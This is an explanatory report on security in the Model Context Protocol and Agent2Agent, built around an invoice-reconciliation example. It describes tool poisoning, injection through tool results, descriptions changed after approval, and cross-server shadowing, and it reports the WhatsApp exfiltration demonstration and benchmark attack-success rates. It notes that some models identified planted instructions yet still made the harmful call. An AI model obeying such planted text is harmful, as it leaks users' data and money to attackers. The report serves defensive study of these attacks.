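# Security of tool protocols and of write authority passed between AI agents

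## How agents reach tools and hand over tasks

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. Given a goal, the model outputs a request for an action, receives the result and outputs the next request, until it produces a final answer or the program stops it. A language model by itself can only write text. To let an agent search a database or send an email, developers give it tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call to read or change something.

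Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It is the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools. A second standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), lets one agent give work to another. As Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes, companies build agents on different models and platforms, and common protocols such as these spare them from building every connection by hand. But the protocols also let an agent use tools that strangers wrote and pass tasks to agents that strangers run, so security depends heavily on who can put text in front of the model and whose rights the model's requests then use.

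Suppose a small company's bookkeeper works with an AI assistant that can read and write the company's mailbox, ledger and payment system. At the end of November, the bookkeeper asks it to reconcile the month's invoices. That means matching each invoice that arrived by email with a ledger entry and a payment, correcting the ledger where the records don't match, and paying whatever is still due. The assistant hands the checking to a second agent, the checker, and keeps the corrections and payments for itself.

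### One tool call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the assistant application the host. The host contains the model, holds the conversation and manages the connections. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The company's assistant therefore contains three clients, one each for the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system.

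Before anyone asks the assistant for the ledger entry for invoice 1047, the ledger client sends its server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all three servers into one registry and gives it to the model. The model picks a tool by reading these descriptions, so an attacker who writes one can plant instructions in it (tool poisoning).

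The model then writes a structured request that names a tool, say `find_entry`, and supplies the argument 1047. The model has no direct connection to the server, so the host intercepts the request and determines which client it belongs to. That client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the name and the argument. The server looks up the entry and returns a result, which may contain text, images or structured data, along with a flag if something failed. The host adds the result to the conversation, the model reads it, and the loop repeats.

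A call that sends money takes the same path as a call that looks up an entry. A server may attach annotations describing a tool's behavior, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The host can refuse to forward a call, and the server can refuse to run it. Each is therefore a possible enforcement point, a check outside the model that can stop a call before it takes effect. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns more of this work to the host, which enforces security policy and consent, withholds the full conversation from servers, and prevents servers from seeing into one another. Servers can still influence one another through the model, though. The payment server cannot read the mailbox, but the model reads results from both, so a line in an email can shape the next request to the payment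 server.

### What changed in July 2026

Before the revision of 28 July 2026, a client and a server opened their connection with a handshake and could then share a session, which kept context that later requests relied on. The revision removed both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. The motive was mostly operational. The project's note on the release candidate explained that a remote server using sessions had to route each client back to the same machine and keep a shared store of session data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now any copy of a server can answer any request.

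Each request therefore has to carry the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports, and it normally includes the client's name as well. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers from inferring anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection. Senders fill in the client's name themselves, the protocol does not verify it, and the specification advises implementers against using it for security decisions.

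Some work still needs memory from one call to the next, such as when the assistant builds up a draft reconciliation on the ledger server over forty calls. The server now links those calls with an explicit handle. The first call returns a short identifier for the draft, and the model includes it as an ordinary argument in every later call. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), presents this as an improvement on hidden session state, because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. However, the identifier now sits in the model's working text, where it can end up in a log or in a message to another agent. Under the specification's guidance, a handle "is a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. The risk from stolen handles therefore depends partly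 on how well servers make this check.

Two smaller changes affect control over tool calls. A tool that needs something from the user partway through a call can return a result marked `input_required`, and the client then repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. The payment server could use this to ask the bookkeeper to confirm an amount. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, expects to use it for queries that would delete data. In the web version of the protocol, requests now also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in front of a company's servers can block calls to a payment tool without reading the message body.

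### What the protocol leaves to others

None of these mechanisms guarantees that it will be used well. The November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) lists security principles, including that users must consent to and understand all data access and operations, and that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. But the same page says that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementers should build the consent flows and access controls themselves.

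MCP fixes the form of the messages between client and server. A well-formed `tools/call` message does not show the server whether a person approved the call, whether the host first displayed any amount involved, or whether the host has an approval screen at all. The client also cannot observe what the server does after it responds.

The sentence reappears in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026. The agency objects that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that some ask users for approval but have no way to record it as a rule. The July revision of MCP has since dealt with one of the agency's broader objections, that servers could start requests to the clients connected to them. A server now has to put its question inside a reply. The division of labour has not changed, however. The July text on tools still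 only recommends human control. It says there "should" always be a person able to deny a tool call, and in internet standards "should" allows an implementer with a reason to do otherwise.

### How many tools, and how many of them act

MCP is widely used. The July 2026 release announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and reported more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so the download figures measure activity rather than the number of users.

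Knowing what the tools do is more useful for security. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study divides them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. A language model sorted the tools, and human validators agreed with it on 81% of those they checked.

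Action tools made up 36% of published tools, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer. Servers with such open-ended access accounted for 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads.

The 65% is based on downloads, so it does not mean that two out of three tool calls change something. Downloads record installations, and installing a server brings in every tool on it, whether or not an agent ever calls them. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, and the data miss servers that run remotely and connectors built into chat applications. The figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The data support the trend towards agents that can alter things better than they support the 65% level.

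Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and about 90% of the downloads, so assistants with access to a ledger and a payment system are still a minority. However, the study found fast growth in potentially high-stakes actions in areas including financial transactions.

### Passing a task to another agent

When the assistant gives the invoice checking to the checker, it makes a handoff, which passes on a task or, in some designs, control of the whole conversation. Often both agents run in one program. The first agent, the orchestrator, divides up the work and writes a brief in plain language. The program then starts a second model loop with that brief, a set of instructions and a list of tools. When the sub-agent has finished, its answer goes back into the orchestrator's conversation much as a tool result would. No standard governs any of this, and the developer decides what the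 sub-agent receives. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, that sub-agents may have their own hidden prompts, memories and credentials, any of which can cause rights to depart from what the user intended.

The checker might also belong to someone else, such as an outside accounting firm. Google launched A2A in April 2025 for such cases. The first stable version followed in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. According to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard. Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside individual apps.

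*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), written for developers, describes four kinds of object in an A2A exchange. The accounting firm publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that describes what its agent can do, how to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. The company's assistant reads the card and sends a message with the request. If the work will take a while, the firm's agent opens a task, which has its own identifier and moves through a fixed set of states. The task may be working, for example, or paused for more input or further authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The assistant can check the state periodically or have updates sent to it. The task's final output, here a list of matched and unmatched invoices, is called an artifact.

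A2A differs from MCP most in how much the caller can see. An MCP server publishes the format of each tool's arguments, and sometimes of its results, and the caller's own host manages the connection to that server. An A2A agent is opaque by design, so the caller cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, consider this an advantage because a client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. That is a fair point about engineering, and the opacity lets competing firms cooperate without exposing their systems. But the bookkeeper cannot tell from the A2A exchange which tools the accounting firm's agent called, or whether it passed the invoices on to a third agent.

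### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. For example, one of November's emails might contain a genuine-looking invoice and, below it, a passage telling the assistant to change a supplier's bank details. The model receives the bookkeeper's request, the tool descriptions and the body of that email as one run of text. Developers can label the parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others, but the text alone doesn't determine which sentences are orders.

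This kind of attack needs no stolen password, because the assistant logs in properly and sends a well-formed call to a tool it is allowed to use. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content gets the same rights as the person who gave the task. Their example is a mailbox, which an agent needs permission to read but where anyone with an email address can leave text for the agent.

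Handing a task to another agent may not contain the damage from planted text. The NSA guidance describes workflows in which one agent's output becomes another's input, so planted text can pass down the chain. If the checker copies the passage into its report, the assistant, which has the payment tool, reads it there.

### Permission and authority

Deciding whether the assistant may change those bank details requires knowing whose rights are in question. A principal is a person, organisation or agent whose rights count when someone decides whether to allow an action. In the invoice case, the principals include the bookkeeper, the company that deployed the assistant, the assistant, and the checker. Each grant of rights from one principal to another has a scope, the set of operations and resources it covers. For example, "read ledger entries dated November" is a narrower scope than "use the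 ledger". A system that has confirmed who sent a request (authentication) must still check whether the request falls within the sender's scope (authorisation).

Writers on object-capability security, an approach in which a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it, distinguish *permission* from *authority*. A principal's permission is what it may do directly, while its authority is what it can bring about, either directly or through others who act for it. An administrator can read permissions off a table of access rights, but authority is harder to establish because it also depends on how everyone else who holds permissions behaves.

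Suppose the company lets the checker read the mailbox and the ledger and do nothing else. If the assistant pays every invoice that the checker marks as correct, the checker can cause a payment. It therefore has write authority (the authority to change, send, delete or pay), even though all its permissions are read-only. If the assistant also compares each invoice with the original order before paying, and pays only into accounts that the bookkeeper has already approved, the checker has much less authority over payments, although its permissions haven't changed.

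The same reasoning applies to the sender of the planted email, who has no account with the company and no permissions on the ledger or the payment system. If the checker relies on the email and the assistant relies on the checker, the sender has authority over the company's money.

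## Text that a server supplies to the model

The author of an MCP server reaches the model earlier than the sender of the planted email, who has to wait until an agent opens the mailbox. The host gives the model the server's list of tools before the user has asked for anything, and someone outside the company may have written any of the text in that list.

### Documentation that steers

A model uses a tool's name, description and input schema to decide whether to call the tool, as well as how to call it. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, treats this as their main value and says a good description conveys why and when to use a parameter, as well as what the parameter is. The Model Context Protocol's draft specification depends on the same effect. If a server keeps something like a draft reconciliation between calls, the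 tool's description should state how long the draft lasts, so that the model can consider this before creating one.

Tool descriptions are meant to influence what the model does. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, observe that a description is documentation to a programmer, but to a language model "it may also be an instruction". The format has no marker to distinguish a fact about the tool, such as "amounts are in euros", from an instruction about another tool.

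Harmless descriptions also contain both kinds of sentence, which makes harmful descriptions hard to pick out. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) wrote a scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected only 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, and it flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine had only directed the model to a more suitable tool on the same server. Schlapbach recommends that designers declare how their tools relate to one another, so careful documentation can resemble an attack.

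### Tool poisoning and its neighbours

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's name, description or schema. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs, which tested the attack on Cursor, an AI code editor. The test used a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read private files on the user's machine and pass their contents along in a spare argument, and the model followed them. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a variant in which the planted text has no effect until the user types a common phrase. The model then forwards the conversation to the attacker.

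Suppose the bookkeeper's company adds a fourth server, a currency converter that a stranger wrote. If the converter's description contains instructions about supplier payments, that is tool poisoning. Three other problems are easy to confuse with it.

In *injection through a tool's results*, the converter's description is harmless, but its answer to a conversion request contains instructions for the model. The person who wrote them may have no connection to the server. For example, the mailbox server can return the planted email even if its operator is honest. A host can review a tool's description before the agent starts work, but each result is new and arrives only after a call.

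*A tool's description can change after approval*, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. For example, the bookkeeper approves a harmless converter, and the next week the server returns a different description. The NSA guidance notes that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or data access without fresh approval. The draft specification lets a server's tools change over time and says that the server "should" notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, but the notice comes from the same server that made the change. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to the maintainers of an MCP software development kit, who rejected the report. The maintainers replied that protection comes from the host's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls".

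In *cross-server influence*, or shadowing, one server's tool description affects how the model uses another server's tools. For example, a converter's description might set a rule for a payment server's tools. The model reads all the descriptions together, so it may apply the rule even if it never calls the converter. Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a trusted email server and a second server offering a bogus adding tool. Text in the adding tool's description made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

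Tool poisoning and injection through results differ in where the text sits, which is the tool's description in the first case and its results in the second. A changed description is defined by when the text arrived, and cross-server influence by whose tools it affects. A single attack can therefore fit several of these categories, as when a poisoned description changes after approval and redirects another server's tool.

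### The WhatsApp demonstration

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), an agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server whose only tool supplied a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but on the second launch the malicious server replaced it with one that set rules for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number through the trusted server, without needing to call the malicious tool.

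The NSA lists the case among its examples of real-world MCP security issues and says that the data left "without user notice or approval". According to the original account, however, Cursor and Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and left most of the message out of view. The user could have refused the call, though few people would have noticed a reason to refuse.

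Two days after publishing, Invariant Labs added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. This injection through a tool result leaked the user's contacts. The researchers had to reword the injected text to work in a tool result, and they found the attack slightly harder. They suggested that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

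One server can also reach another through an ordinary software flaw. Until version 0.2.1 fixed the problem, a WhatsApp server for MCP ran a local interface that required no login, according to *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Any program running under the user's account, including another MCP server, could send messages and read files through it. The OSV vulnerability database's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. Isolating the servers' code from one another would have limited the damage, but isolation does nothing against the Invariant Labs attack, which only requires the model to read both servers' descriptions.

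### Two tools with one name

The NSA also reports attacks that exploit collisions between tool names. Some programs that coordinate MCP tools look up tools by name in public registries or among local modules, so an attacker who publishes code under a familiar name may get the program to load it. If the converter also offers a tool called `find_entry`, the host may send the converter a call that the model made to the ledger's `find_entry`.

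This is a form of cross-server influence that works through the host's lookup. It is not tool poisoning, because the name contains no instruction and the model has made no mistake, so even a model that recognised every planted instruction would be exposed to it.

The draft specification says that tool names "should" be unique within one server, but it doesn't require them to be unique across servers. It says a host that combines several servers should tell duplicates apart, for instance by adding a prefix. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as the prefix, since two servers may give the same one. The host therefore has to assign its own label to each server.

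A simple check for duplicate tool names measurably lowers the success rate of attacks. In 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks (libraries for building agents) they tested, refuses to register duplicates, and attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time, against 23% to 26% for most of the others. But for five of the other frameworks, the connectors failed or dropped one tool when names clashed. The researchers therefore merged those tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition, so the success rates for these five partly reflect that choice.

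### How often models comply

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark of tool poisoning on real servers. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers and used language models to draft 1,348 test cases, which they checked by hand. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, and the harmful action uses a legitimate tool on the real server. The researchers placed the poisoned definition beside the server's own tools, gave the model the request and recorded the call it wrote. They counted an attack as successful when the model called the legitimate tool to carry out the planted action.

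Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time if the user had asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% if the user had asked for something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call itself matches the request.

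Models rarely refused, and even the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text, which is weaker protection than recognising it. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. For example, switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%.

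They also moved attack texts written for tool results into descriptions, where the texts almost never worked. They attribute this to a result standing out because it is the most recent thing the model has read, which is nearly the reverse of what Invariant Labs suggested. The moved texts contained a command but didn't say when or why to act on it, while MCPTox's own texts included all three. Neither experiment settles the matter, because both teams found that text written for one position works poorly in the other, and that alone could explain their results.

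#### Newer models

The models tested in MCPTox are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, including several released that year. They ran each model with each of 11 frameworks and with a direct connection to the OpenAI interface, for a total of 9,720 combinations of model, set-up and scenario. A legitimate server offered file and web tools, and a malicious server supplied the poisoned text. A separate program stood in for the attacker's server and recorded anything the agent sent to it.

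Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a verdict, but the models differed enormously.

| Model | Attack success in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

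Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, and Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. The MCPTox pattern, in which stronger models were easier to steer, therefore does not always hold. Mistral's newer models resisted less well than its older ones, so newer models are not always safer either. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

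DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% here and 70.9% in MCPTox. A gap that large means rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly, and a low score mainly measures resistance to one set of texts. Shaikh and Montaruli adapted their scenarios from published techniques, which the newer models may have seen in training. An attacker who writes new text for a particular model could succeed more often.

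*Success* also covers different degrees of harm. In 12.1% of successful attacks, the planted secret verifiably reached the stand-in server, and in another 23.0% the server received a request without the secret. The remaining 64.9% were tool calls with no recorded contact with the server. About half of the successes were calls to dummy tools that sent nothing by design, so working tools would probably have leaked the secret in more than 12.1% of cases.

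Scoring errors can also inflate the number of successful attacks, as Ahmed and Abbas found when they audited their own experiment on four small models. Their scoring program used a label marking whether the tool text was poisoned, and could report a successful attack only when it was. In those cases, it scored agents as compromised even when they had used two tools exactly as the user had authorised. Rescoring without the label reclassified 58 supposed attacks as ordinary completed tasks and left four real violations. Shaikh and Montaruli's scoring is more reliable, because it searches for the attacker's address or the planted secret and they checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. But they ran no comparison without poisoned text, and in 290 of the attacks they counted as successful, the agent only opened the file containing the secret, which it might occasionally do unprompted.

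Smaller tests on tools that web pages offer to agents also found uneven progress. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the five attacks that relied on the wording of a description became less successful on the newer models, by 13 to 18 percentage points, and the success rates of the other two did not change. Two attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

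### What the application adds

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the software around the model in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. In November 2025 they gave seven applications four kinds of poisoned tool. The planted text was meant to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, show a deceptive link, or download and run a script.

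| Application | Model | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | blocked | partial | blocked | blocked |
| Cursor | several, by default | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | blocked | blocked | blocked | succeeded |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | blocked | blocked | partial | blocked |
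| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | partial | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | partial | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | partial | partial | blocked | partial |

Five of the seven applications did not check descriptions at all before passing them to the model, and the other two checked them only partly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their design cannot establish this because the models varied too. Cursor, which failed every test, was running its default mix of models. In several of the successful defences, the model itself refused, and Gemini CLI and Claude Code blocked the deceptive link only because they run in a text terminal that cannot display one. The clearest evidence that the application matters comes from the test involving files, where Claude Desktop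 and Claude Code ran the same model and only Claude Desktop fully blocked the attack.

Shaikh and Montaruli could better separate the effects of model and framework because they ran the same models through every framework. Nine of their twelve set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, while rates varied far more between models. They found no deliberate check on tool descriptions in any framework's code. They reported such weaknesses to four organisations, and all four declined responsibility for fixing them. LangChain, which makes the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that its AutoGen documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. That position is consistent, but it leaves safety to whoever decides which servers to install.

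### Annotations: hint or contract

A tool definition can also carry annotations, which are meant to help the host decide how carefully to handle the tool. MCP added them in March 2025. They consist of a display title and four true-or-false values. The Model Context Protocol blog post about them explains what a client should assume when a server omits one of these values.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
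|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities, such as the web? | Yes |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A host could use the annotations to skip the confirmation step for `find_entry`, which only reads the ledger, and to show a warning before a call that deletes entries.

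The server's author fills in a tool's annotations, so a tool that deletes files can carry `readOnlyHint: true`. This is the reason for the rule against trusting annotations from untrusted servers. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but he wondered how a client could use the flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer replied that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, and especially those that describe what a tool does. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints and lets each client decide how far to rely on them, based on its familiarity with the server.

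For untrusted servers, the defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. A hint that matches its default adds nothing, and one that differs gives the client a reason to be less careful, which is what a dishonest author would want. A client that applies the defaults therefore loses no protection by ignoring an untrusted server's hints. An honest warning can help only if the client does not apply the defaults, and the maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they apply them.

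In their later answer, the maintainers distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful when some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on the statement being true, it must be a contract, enforced by something other than the annotation, such as access rights, network controls or a sandbox. The ledger server's `readOnlyHint` is a hint, whereas a ledger account without write permission is a contract because it prevents writes even if the label is false.

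A client can reasonably use a trusted server's hints to decide which calls need confirmation. A company that runs its own ledger server, for example, has reason to believe that server's hints. But the maintainers report that most clients trust any installed server, so they trust a stranger's currency converter as much as the company's own ledger server.

Annotations can also carry the attacks they are supposed to help contain. When Shaikh and Montaruli planted instructions in annotations, 24.3% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than the overall rate. Even a truthful annotation describes only what happens when the agent calls the tool. In the WhatsApp demonstration, `readOnlyHint: true` would have been accurate for the fact-of-the-day tool because calling it changed nothing, but the tool's description still caused harm.

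## What it means to vet a server

The bookkeeper's company has to decide for itself which servers to install. Suppose it is choosing a currency converter and finds one labeled "vetted". The label could stand for any of four claims, each supported by different practices.

| Claim | Practices that support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher is who it says it is | Registry namespace checks, signing | Whether the publisher is honest or careful |
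| The code has no known flaws | Code scanning and audit | Flaws that nobody has found yet, and harmful code that works as its author intended |
| The server behaves as described | Directory review, sandboxed testing | Behaviour that the test did not trigger or the reviewer did not look for |
| It is still the server that somebody checked | Version pinning, signing | Changes on machines that the publisher runs, and flaws that come to light later |

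A registry that checks namespaces requires people to show that they control a web domain or code-hosting account before they publish under a name based on it. In directory review, a person or program examines a server before the directory lists it. In sandbox testing, a tester runs the server in isolation and watches which files it opens and where it sends data. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file. Version pinning restricts the installer to one exact release.

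A registry listing is weak evidence for any of the four claims. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, nine of eleven MCP registries accepted a malicious test package. Most of the remedies are older than MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists 34 threats to MCP deployments and classifies 19 of them as conventional.

### The postmark-mcp package

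In September 2025, the package `postmark-mcp` appeared on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. From version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, it also sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Koi, the security company that discovered this, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. The server itself added the extra recipient after the model had made a proper call, so the attack needed no planted instructions.

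Koi traced the package to a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, so the package would have passed a check that its publisher was a real person. But its name copied that of an official library, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm. A namespace check would have revealed that the package was not Postmark's, at least to a user who knew to look for Postmark's domain.

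Plain npm names don't assure users of who published a package, since they go to whoever registers them first. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that in June 2026 someone used one to imitate the official MCP server for Postgres databases. The package sent out information, including the computer's name, as soon as a user installed it, so reviewing its tools before the first call would have been too late.

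A scanner for known flaws would probably have passed `postmark-mcp`, because the code did what its author intended. Sandboxed testing could have caught the extra recipient, but only if the tester inspected the outgoing email as well as the reply to the agent. Pinning would have protected anyone who already had an earlier version, since OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) dates the malicious behaviour to 1.0.16. Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions.

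Postmark's statement says the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious release. An attacker can therefore build up a long version history very quickly. ThaiCERT counted 1,643 downloads in total, which fits Koi's figure of 1,500 a week for a package that lasted less than a fortnight. Neither figure measures how many people used the package to send email.

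### What code scanners find

Most servers with security problems are the result of developers' mistakes, which code scanners look for. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) scanned 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers for tools that pass an argument to a system command, a web request or a file path without adequate checks. Their system first traces how data moves through the code, then has an agent try to trigger each suspected flaw. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. By publication, 67 of them had received an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

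In a comparison with two existing scanners, VIPER-MCP had a false-positive rate of 0%, against 24.6% and 43.1% for the others. It missed 7.7% of flaws, while they missed 63.8% and 73.1%. Its false-positive rate is zero largely because it reports only flaws that it has triggered. Researchers can count misses only among flaws they already know about, so the 7.7% does not measure how many flaws remain in the 39,884 repositories. The study also left out authentication, deployment settings and tools whose stated purpose is to run commands.

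If every one of the 106 flaws was in a different repository, they would affect about 0.3% of those scanned. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, arrived at a far higher estimate of 3.1% to 8.6% of some 19,000 repositories. They used language models to read the code in stages:

- An agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws.
- A second pass with the same model reduced these to just over 15,000.
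- An agent running a different model examined a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438.
- The researchers checked the 438 by hand and confirmed 93.

Of the alerts that survived three rounds of automated review, 21.2% were real. In more than half of the 438, the agent had ignored the context, for instance by reporting a way to write to a database that the server already let users write to.

Oliveira and Fiser's estimate for the whole population, about 770, is miscalculated. They multiplied the confirmed share of the sampled alerts, 4.1%, by the number of repositories, but one repository can produce several alerts or none. Multiplying by the 15,000 alerts instead gives a little over 600 flaws. These would affect fewer than 600 repositories if they cluster as they did in the sample, where the 93 flaws came from 68 repositories. The true number could still be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849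 alerts that the last agent discarded.

Even after this correction, the two studies' results differ severalfold, and the studies counted different things. SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, was the most common flaw in the Trend Micro sample but was not one of the three kinds that Sun and colleagues looked for. They also counted a flaw only when an agent triggered it, which is a stricter test than a reviewer's judgement.

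A scanner's definition of a flaw matters as much as its accuracy. Oliveira and Fiser told their agent not to report missing authentication, since most MCP servers are known to lack it. A server that lets anyone call its tools could therefore get a clean result. That exclusion was sensible for a study of coding errors, but a buyer who reads "no known flaws" is unlikely to expect it.

### The same flaw at Google, JPMorgan and two governments

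A well-known publisher doesn't guarantee careful code either. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes server-side request forgery, in which a tool fetches a web address supplied by the agent without checking where it leads. Whoever steers the agent can then make the server contact systems inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported the flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it. At Google, the flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP server for databases and received a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in October 2026.

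JPMorgan's server shows how a partial check can mislead a reviewer. It had two tools that fetched content. One compared the address with a list of approved domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so a review of the original would have found nothing wrong.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes support the idea that the mistake is easy to make, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw and the account doesn't say how many servers were sound. For the company choosing a converter, the cases mainly show that a verified publisher with a large security team can still ship an unsafe tool.

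### When a pinned version goes bad

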